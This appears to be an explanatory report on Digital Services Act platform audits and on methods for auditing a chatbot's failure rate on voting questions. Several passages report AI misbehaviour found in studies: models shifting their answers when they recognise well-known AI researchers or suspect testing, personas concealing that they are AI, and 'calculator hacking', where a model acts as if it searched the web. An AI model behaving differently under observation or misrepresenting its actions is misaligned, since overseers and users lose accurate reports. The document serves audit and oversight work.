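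For elections, Sekwenz and colleagues recommend taking several samples from the period before the vote, covering every member state and language. Even sorting posts by language takes judgment, since a TikTok video can have a French speaker, German text in the background and English hashtags. Auditors also need context, because a comment like "yes, let's do that" looks harmless until they read the antisemitic post it replies to. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that at least two people judge each item against a written codebook, that the auditor measure how often the two agree, and that a panel of experts settle the disagreements. An auditor could grade chatbot answers in the same way, since the method doesn't depend on the content being a social media post.

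### Results of the first three rounds

The first round produced 19 reports at the end of 2024, and the second produced 23 a year later. The main comparison of the two is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits, and its first-round clients included TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon, so it is not a neutral observer. It found that the share of auditors' opinions on single obligations that were positive rose from 72 per cent in the first round to 79 per cent in the second. The share that were positive with comments fell from 17 to 15 per cent, and the share that were negative fell from 11 to 6 per cent.

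In the second round of audits, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. A service has dozens of obligations, and failing one is normally enough for a negative opinion. Only Stripchat, an adult webcam site, got a fully positive result, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The share of negative audit opinions on the rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what to show each user, fell from between 13 and 25 per cent in the first round to zero in the second. But the share of negative opinions on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions on content they report, and of how to challenge those decisions, rose from 15 to 43 per cent.

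The overall comparison is weaker than it looks. Four services had their first audit in the second round, so the two groups are not the same. KPMG's percentages for each round also add up to 100 without the cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors avoid the most disputed obligations, leaving out those cases makes the results look better. KPMG's figures for individual obligations include them, as these second-round examples show:

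| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify people of decisions and redress (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

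Fewer than a third of the audit opinions on assessing and mitigating systemic risks were fully positive, although these duties are central to the law. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective wording of the two articles that set out these duties.

Results for different platforms are also hard to compare. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. KPMG doesn't explain the change, so readers can't tell whether Wikipedia's compliance got worse or its audit got stricter.

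The third round has a wider scope. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected it to include the code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, and thought auditors might use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. Scott and Jahangir described the first reports on 1 December 2026, when some were still missing. There are no totals yet to compare with the earlier rounds.

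In one early result, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected that argument, which shows that an auditor paid by a platform can still judge the substance of what the platform does.

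Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed, nobody can tell whether the labelling works well.

### Audit criteria taken from the company

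Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and found little in them about what the law requires in practice. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each DSA provision as the audit criterion and added Meta's own definitions of terms where Meta had them.

For example, Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta starts suspending users at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no case in which EY explained why any of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

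An audit can miss a breach if the auditor hasn't defined what compliance requires. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but did not keep the setting after a user chose it. EY, the auditor, reported no problem, but it had not worked out what a real choice would require.

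The auditors had reasons for holding back. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The delegated regulation partly supports this approach, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this requirement can only mean using compatible measurements. If the company also decides what the law means, the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own interpretation.

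Holznagel has the better argument, but under his solution two platforms with the same policy may get opposite opinions, because each auditor decides what "frequently" means. He accepts this and thinks that competing interpretations will help to settle what the law requires. Until then, the results would be hard to compare. Zornetta points out that comparison is already difficult because platforms use different metrics and reporting formats.

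FTI dealt with one vague term more openly in its first-round audit of X. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language. FTI applied specific readability tests and disclosed its benchmark, so readers can see what X had to achieve even if they disagree with the benchmark. An auditor of a chatbot's voting answers could also apply specific tests and disclose the benchmark.

Publishing the companies' definitions is useful in itself. Before the audits, outsiders did not know that Meta took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours.

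### Little testing and no opinion on algorithms

The first audits also involved little testing of how the platforms behaved. The DSA requires a platform to confirm that it has received a notice about illegal content. To check this at Facebook, EY inspected "a submission" and found that the confirmation went out automatically. Holznagel complains that readers don't learn whether auditors tried different interfaces, inputs or types of account. He notes that under an earlier German law on illegal content, evaluators sent platforms large numbers of notices and recorded what happened.

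*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how first-round auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. The audits varied widely in method and technical depth, even though the rules were the same for all four platforms. The paper traces the audits' weakness to ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard the auditors followed. The standard's techniques include inspecting records, observing staff, asking questions and repeating a procedure. These suit a payment control that works the same way every day, but not a recommender system, which responds to each user and keeps changing.

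Inspecting documents can miss problems that testing a system reveals. TikTok tells users why it has recommended a video. In one cited study, researchers set up accounts that had never commented on anything, yet for 34 per cent of the videos these accounts received, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have reached a false conclusion about how the system worked.

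Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to simulate users. To check the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, an auditor could create several accounts registered to 15-year-olds, have some watch football and others watch make-up videos, and compare the advertisements. If the make-up accounts consistently got more advertisements for cosmetics, the auditor would have evidence of profiling, whatever the company's stated policy. Small choices, such as account settings or session length, can change the conclusion. But the method is easier to apply to chatbots than most of the auditors' other techniques, because sending a prompt and reading the answer already simulates a user.

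The large accounting firms declined to give assurance about the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY said it was giving no opinion or assurance of any kind about how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY's reason was that algorithms may not consistently work as intended or with enough precision, and may reproduce their programmers' biases.

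Holznagel sees these as reasons to test the algorithms rather than exclude them. EY did examine them to some extent. For instance, it inspected YouTube's documentation and code and found that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched the public description. EY therefore examined more than it will vouch for under the disclaimer. Even so, an audit with this exclusion cannot support much confidence in a recommender system. In an audit of a chatbot, the same exclusion would remove the main subject, because the algorithm writes the content.

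Auditors were similarly cautious about systemic risks. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and concluded that most auditors had only checked procedures. They confirmed that a risk assessment existed and that the company had linked each risk to a safeguard, but rarely judged whether the company had found the right risks. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment. Saying that a particular feature should have had one would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

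The risk assessments need closer scrutiny. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reviewed three years of assessments and found five major gaps. The group considers the assessments unlikely, in their present form, to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

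FTI's first-round audit of X was again an exception. X leaves some borderline posts online but limits how many people see them. X had presented this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI objected that it could also create risk. FTI also found that X had failed to produce an assessment of data-related risks that the company said it had. FTI gave negative opinions on X's risk assessment and on its safeguards. X declined to carry out the recommendations and later replaced FTI with another auditor.

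### No conclusion during an investigation

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. These included provisions on systemic risks and the protection of minors. The Commission was already investigating both platforms.

EY explained that the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence, so it could not be sure its own evidence was sufficient. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte, recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects auditors are also worried about liability, because they could face legal or professional challenges if the Commission later contradicted them.

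Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip an obligation because the Commission is investigating it. An auditor might be justified in giving no conclusion if the company had withheld information, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI was able to issue opinions on X while the Commission was investigating the same obligations.

The auditors' concern is understandable, since the Commission can demand internal documents that an auditor may never see. But an auditor never has all the evidence, and reasonable assurance doesn't require it. The auditor could report the tests and their results, state that the Commission may have other information, and limit the opinion to the evidence available. Refusing to give any opinion leaves the public with the least information about the most concerning issues. The refusal can also last for years, especially if a company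 appeals.

In November 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk that its main feed draws users into long runs of similar, harmful videos (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). If the finding stands, TikTok breached Articles 34 and 35, the two articles on systemic risks about which KPMG's first audit reached no conclusion. Albert writes that the Commission has not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way.

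### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

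The Commission gave no date for the first audit. If it covers the first full year of duties, it will run until about January 2028, and OpenAI will then have up to three months to publish the report. Earlier designations took similarly long to produce audit reports. XNXX, a pornography site that the Commission designated in July 2024, had not published one by December 2025.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Before the designation, lawyers debated whether a service that composes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, based on its function. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service that responds to prompts, including by searching the web.

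In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) conclude that the search function is covered, but that it is unsettled whether ordinary chat, in which the model may answer without searching, is covered too. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. However, Article 34 requires a company to assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and they argue that the chat function may be one of these.

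An audit limited to search could miss many of the wrong answers that ChatGPT gives voters. Suppose two people ask it when voter registration closes. For one, it searches the web and cites an election office, and for the other, it answers from what the model learned in training. The users may not notice any difference, but the audit covers the first answer and may not cover the second, which is probably more likely to be out of date.

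Whatever the scope, the auditor will need a measure to replace prevalence, the share of views that fall on bad content. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, unlike a post that can have a million views, so the equivalent measure is the failure rate, the share of bad answers to the questions people really ask. The DSA and the delegated regulation prescribe no such measure, and auditors may start from the company's own benchmarks, so OpenAI could end up proposing how to measure its own failures.

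Only OpenAI has a full record of what ChatGPT users ask. A random sample of logged conversations would be like a sample of posts taken after moderation, because it contains the answers that users received. To judge the safeguards as well, the auditor would need the drafts that a filter blocked and the questions that the model refused to answer. Because the conversations are private, the auditor could not publish them for others to check, as researchers can with public posts. Without the logs, the auditor would have to write questions and send them to ChatGPT, and the resulting failure rate would apply to real users only if those questions resembled the ones users ask.

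A failure rate also does not show how far a single error has spread. On social media, one false post about closing times may reach 50,000 people, and the view count records this. A chatbot might give the same false time to 50,000 people in 50,000 differently worded answers. To notice the pattern, the auditor has to group the answers by topic and place before counting the errors. Complaints are also less likely to reveal it. People who know the right time can report a false post when they see it, but usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may not know it is wrong.

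## Why the same system gives different answers, including to auditors

Two voters can ask a chatbot the same question in the same minute and get different answers. So can two auditors, and neither can tell at first whether the other made a mistake. Auditors can hold some causes of this variation constant and record others without controlling them. They can only sample the rest, by collecting answers under the full range of conditions that users meet. Holding a cause constant makes a test easier to repeat but can make it less like what the public experiences.

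### Random drawing of words

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable piece of text. The software divides each logit *z* by the temperature *T* before it applies the softmax:

probability of piece *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ the sum of e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all pieces *j*

At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. In the earlier made-up example, the correct registration date, 5 October, had a probability of 97 per cent and the 15th had 2 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the chance of the 15th falls to about 0.04 per cent. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable piece, so the 15th never appears.

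Auditors who reach a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it prompts, can often set the temperature themselves. A temperature of 0 makes answers more repeatable, but if the public product runs at temperature 1, the auditor will miss an error that 1 voter in 50 receives. It is better to use the product's own setting and ask each question many times.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true. In 2025, using GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9 per cent of the hypotheses and changed its answer on 13.2 per cent. It was wrong all ten times on the remaining 13.9 per cent, so repeating a question exposes only some of the errors.

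The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a model's total score on exam-style questions never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs, though changes in individual answers could have cancelled out. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for 6,075 forecasts, three times each. About 96 per cent of the variance was between different forecasts, and the rest was between repeats of the same forecast.

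Answers vary more when the task is more open. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data repeatedly, and two runs reached different conclusions 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's reference, scored 0.921 on a measure of similarity between runs, against an average of 0.664 for all questions. This suggests that an auditor would need to repeat "When is the deadline?" fewer times than "How do I vote if I have just moved?"

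### Rounding on a busy server

Answers can differ even at temperature 0. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8 and rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

A server usually processes prompts from several users together, in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of additions inside the model. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the logits, which are the model's scores for possible next pieces of text. If two pieces have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything after that point may differ.

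Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the problem to these batches. The company sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (word pieces). At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a grader checking facts would have marked them alike. An auditor should count changes in correctness separately from changes in wording.

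The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions were slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for producing repeatable answers in SGLang, open-source software for running models.

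Whoever runs the model can therefore remove this cause of variation, but an outside auditor cannot and has to sample repeatedly to account for it. The auditor should also record the hardware if the company discloses it, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips change answers. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the steps that follow.

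### The wording and language of the question

The logits depend on the whole text of the prompt, so two questions with the same meaning can produce different answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews earlier work on this, including a 2023 study in which Sclar and co-authors showed that changes in formatting alone could make a large difference to a model's performance.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects several measurements. In one, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 per cent with the worst wording and 45 percentage points higher with the best. That model dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. Another study ran more than 6.5 million tests on 20 models and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. An auditor who compares two companies' chatbots with one set of wordings could therefore favour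 one of them by accident.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. It found major inconsistencies across languages in the chatbots' refusals to answer, so an auditor who tests in only one language cannot assume the result holds in others. Copilot's refusals seem to have come from a separate layer on top of the model, so a test of the model alone would miss them.

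An auditor can keep the wording of a prompt the same, and should when comparing this month's answers with last month's. But the resulting failure rate applies only to that wording. To estimate the failure rate users experience, the auditor has to test many phrasings, and asking another language model to write them is not enough. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied how people ask whether they are talking to an AI and found their questions far more diverse than machine-written ones. For the voting chatbot, questions people have asked election offices would be a better source.

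### Earlier conversation and memory

Along with the latest question, a model usually receives the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, notes about the user from past conversations. Some of the resulting variation in answers is useful. For example, a voter who has mentioned moving from Ohio to Texas should get the Texas deadline. The auditor has to separate useful variation from changes that nobody would want, such as a different deadline for Democrats.

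Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US election and combined each with 22 variations, some of which added a statement like "I am a Democrat". They put the more than 12,000 resulting questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November. Such statements affected every model's answers to some degree. In the first analysis, Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT models. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely announce their politics so bluntly, so the study tests whether identity can affect answers more than it measures how often it does.

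Newer studies also find that a model's answers depend on the user. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in one study shifted what they wrote towards the user's political leaning. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models with information about the user, such as personality traits and past conversations. This made the models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

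Auditors can remove this cause of variation. Stanusch and colleagues advise using a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for every prompt, and staying logged out where the product allows it. The results then show what a first-time visitor would get. To learn what regular users get, auditors have to set up accounts with different histories and keep a full copy of each history.

### Hidden instructions

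The operator's system prompt also shapes the answer. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) assigned professional roles to 16 models and ran 19,200 trials to test whether they would disclose that they were AI systems. When first asked about their expertise, models acting as a financial adviser disclosed this in 30.8 per cent of trials, compared with 3.5 per cent for models acting as a neurosurgeon. Small additions to the prompt can matter as much as the role. In another of the paper's experiments, explicit permission to disclose raised one reasoning model's rate from 10.5 to 91.0 per cent.

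A test of a model under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses a different one. If the voting chatbot's operator adds "keep answers short" to the system prompt, the model may leave out which identity document voters must bring. An auditor who uses an API can write a system prompt and hold it constant, but only the operator can supply the prompt used in the public product. Without the operator's help, an auditor has to test the product as it is and record the system prompt as "not disclosed".

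The operator can also change these instructions overnight. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of its chatbot, Grok, with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Live web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the results to the prompt. Those results can change from hour to hour and from place to place. A chatbot that cites a county website will give a new answer when the county corrects the page, even though the model has not changed.

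Cen and colleagues gave some models search tools and left others offline. They also separated questions whose answers should have stayed the same throughout the campaign from questions whose answers could change with events. If an offline model changes its answer to a question about a fixed fact, the news cannot be the reason. However, none of the four analyses in their paper isolates how much search changed the answers.

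*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) covered differences between places by having automated users in different countries ask questions in English, the local language or both. A human checked the translations. An auditor of the voting chatbot could similarly ask it questions from several states on the same day.

Auditors cannot stop web pages from changing, but they can record when and where they asked each question and save a copy of every page the chatbot cites. A reviewer can then see whether the chatbot misread a correct page or accurately repeated an error on it. The company would need to fix these two problems in different ways.

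### Silent updates and faults

Companies also change the model. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT that were openly identified as different. Auditors have more trouble when a provider changes the system without changing its name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is an address where a provider serves a particular model. Each time, they requested only the first piece of the answer, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. Because of rounding, these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged them over 24 readings, averaged the next 24, and calculated

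*S* = the mean, over all candidate pieces, of |average before − average after|.

They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes were to models whose weights anyone can download, so users might have expected them to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

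The changes remain "suspected" because the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The result for OpenAI also covers only certain API models, not the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI can change the system prompt or search tool separately.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities, so they developed a test that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that both appear when someone repeats the prompt at temperature 0. Even a slight change to the model tends to make one word clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. They confirmed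 one of these, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one, in the public log of the provider, Together AI.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so an auditor could easily run them alongside the main test. The auditor could use them to decide when to test again, though they would not show whether the voting answers had got better or worse.

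Faults can have the same effect as updates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a routing error in August 2025 sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, this affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. An auditor who tested the model through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault. Anthropic's own evaluations also did not detect the problem that users were reporting.

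The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up requests. An auditor who repeated a prompt a hundred times in one session might therefore get every answer from a faulty server, or none. Auditors cannot control which server responds, but they can spread the repeats over several days, accounts and routes to the model, and record the route used for each answer.

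### Whether the public uses the tested system

Companies often give auditors an API or a special account, while the public uses an app. Statistical tests can help show whether two interfaces serve the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of answers from a trusted reference and another interface to test whether they come from the same distribution.

The auditor sends the same prompts to both interfaces and collects many answers from each. One version of the test compares two answers by counting the positions where their characters or pieces differ. If the interfaces are the same, an answer from one and an answer from the other should be about as similar as two answers from the same interface. If the answers from different interfaces are less similar than chance can explain, the auditor concludes that the interfaces differ.

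This method works with text alone. *DiFR* (2025) compares it with another test, in which the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and checks how the words from the other interface rank by probability in the copy. If the model's weights are secret, only the company or someone with its permission can run this test.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. In other cases the test found no difference, but the paper warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service. A pass means only that the test found no difference with these prompts and this many answers. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the test will also wrongly suggest a difference in about 1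 in 20 comparisons between identical interfaces.

Suppose the company behind the voting chatbot gives the auditor an API without the app's system prompt and filter. The auditor can ask the same voting questions through the API and through ordinary accounts at the same hours. The answers may well differ even though the underlying model is the same, and finding such a difference is useful because the claim concerns the answers voters receive. If the answers do differ, the simplest remedy is to measure the failure rate in the app.

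### Who seems to be asking

Even when auditors test the right product, their identity may affect the answers. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) called a model's ability to identify and adapt to its conversation partner "interlocutor awareness". In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a larger study of how models respond to particular users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. They put each user's name, e-mail address and occupation into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally gives the model a logged-in user's e-mail address.

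The tasks had nothing to do with the user. The models had to predict their own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests. With well-known AI people, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident in their predictions of their own behaviour than with the general public, and they gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some individuals had larger ones. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 percentage points. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

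The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Auditors cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal such effects, because it explicitly referred to recognising the user in only 118 of the 14,066 trials in the main experiment.

None of the tasks asked for a simple fact, so the study does not show that a chatbot would give an auditor a different registration deadline. But the pattern also appeared when the e-mail address was the only clue, so logging in with a work address might affect the answers an auditor gets. To check, the auditor can ask the same questions from work and ordinary accounts and compare the failure rates.

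Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample the model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people evaluate random samples of real use, because it does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

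The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. If the company says that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its chatbot's voting answers in October were wrong, the best evidence is a random sample of October's real answers, since no tester influenced them. But if a court might move a voting deadline next week, past conversations can't show how the chatbot would respond, so the auditor has to construct a test. An auditor who has both kinds of evidence should compare them. If the chatbot gets 1 in 2,000 ordinary questions wrong in tests but 1 in 400 in real use, the tests are a poor substitute for real use until someone explains the difference.

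### The audit record

Since a second auditor may never get the same answer again, the first must keep each answer in full, together with the conditions that produced it. For one question to the voting chatbot, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company's dated version name, and the public website as the route |
| Full prompt | Exact question, no earlier conversation, memory off, system prompt not disclosed |
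| Settings | Web search on, standard reasoning, temperature not disclosed |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Location | Internet address in Ohio, browser in Spanish, ordinary account |
| Number of repeats | 20 over five days, including refusals and error messages |

When a setting is unknown, the auditor should say so rather than guess. A reviewer who reads "temperature not disclosed" can see that the setting may have changed between two tests, whereas an assumed value would hide this. A marketing name such as "ChatGPT" is also too vague, because the company can change the model behind it. Zhong and colleagues were more exact, fixing the Claude Code version at 2.1.197 and the date shown to the model at 16 June 2026. Stanusch and colleagues kept the IP address and browser settings the same across their automated tests, using a Dutch address wherever possible.

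The auditor must keep the answer from every repeat, because saving only the most striking of 20 answers makes a rare error look typical. More repeats also let the auditor estimate the failure rate more precisely.

With this record, a second auditor can grade the stored answers again, which tests the first auditor's judgment and requires no access to the chatbot. The second auditor can also ask the chatbot the same questions under the same conditions. The new answers will rarely match the old ones word for word, but the failure rates should be close. If they are not, the second auditor can look for an entry in the record that has changed, such as the model version, and test whether it explains the difference.

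## Estimating a failure rate from a sample of prompts

After collecting and grading the answers, the auditor checks the voting claim by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total and comparing the result with 1 in 1,000. The result depends on the choice of prompts, since a chatbot can meet the claim on one set and fail it on another. Also, 3,000 answers can provide as little information about the failure rate as 300 independent ones.

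### Choosing the prompts

A chatbot's failure rate depends on the population of prompts used to test it. The auditor can use questions that people have asked chatbots, questions written by experts, or prompts designed to make the chatbot fail.

A random sample of the voting questions users asked in October shows how often they got wrong instructions that month, which is what the company's claim is about. The sample correctly gives more weight to common questions, so one that 10,000 people asked is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that a single person asked.

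To test how well the chatbot knows election law, a lawyer might write 500 questions covering every state's rules on absentee ballots and on voting after a conviction. If the chatbot got 2 per cent of them wrong, the company's claim could still be true, because voters may rarely ask such hard questions.

Testing with hostile prompts shows whether a determined person can get the chatbot to give false instructions, for example to spread them. Like other red-teaming, it does not show how common failures are.

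OpenAI has compared two of these populations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, and the researchers later compared the rates with those in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When a misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For prohibited content, such as sexual material, the researchers could also compare the random sample with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused failures before. In these categories, the random sample predicted the direction correctly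 92 per cent of the time and the selected prompts 54 per cent, which is close to chance.

The random sample was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. Representative prompts are therefore not enough if the auditor sends them to a different system from the one people use.

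Outside auditors usually have no logs to sample from. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's newer models answer about 100,000 of these prompts. The estimated failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, but far less accurate for failures connected with agents. That is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to settle the voting claim. If the auditor measured 1 in 2,000, a threefold error would put the true rate anywhere between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 670.

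The auditor also has to select prompts at random from the chosen population. Sekwenz and colleagues contrast this with convenience sampling, in which researchers take whatever is easiest to get. An auditor who sampled questions from the company's complaints inbox, for example, would greatly overestimate the failure rate.

### How many answers the claim needs

Suppose the auditor draws *n* questions at random, collects one answer to each, and finds none wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, the auditor sets that chance to 5 per cent:

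(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

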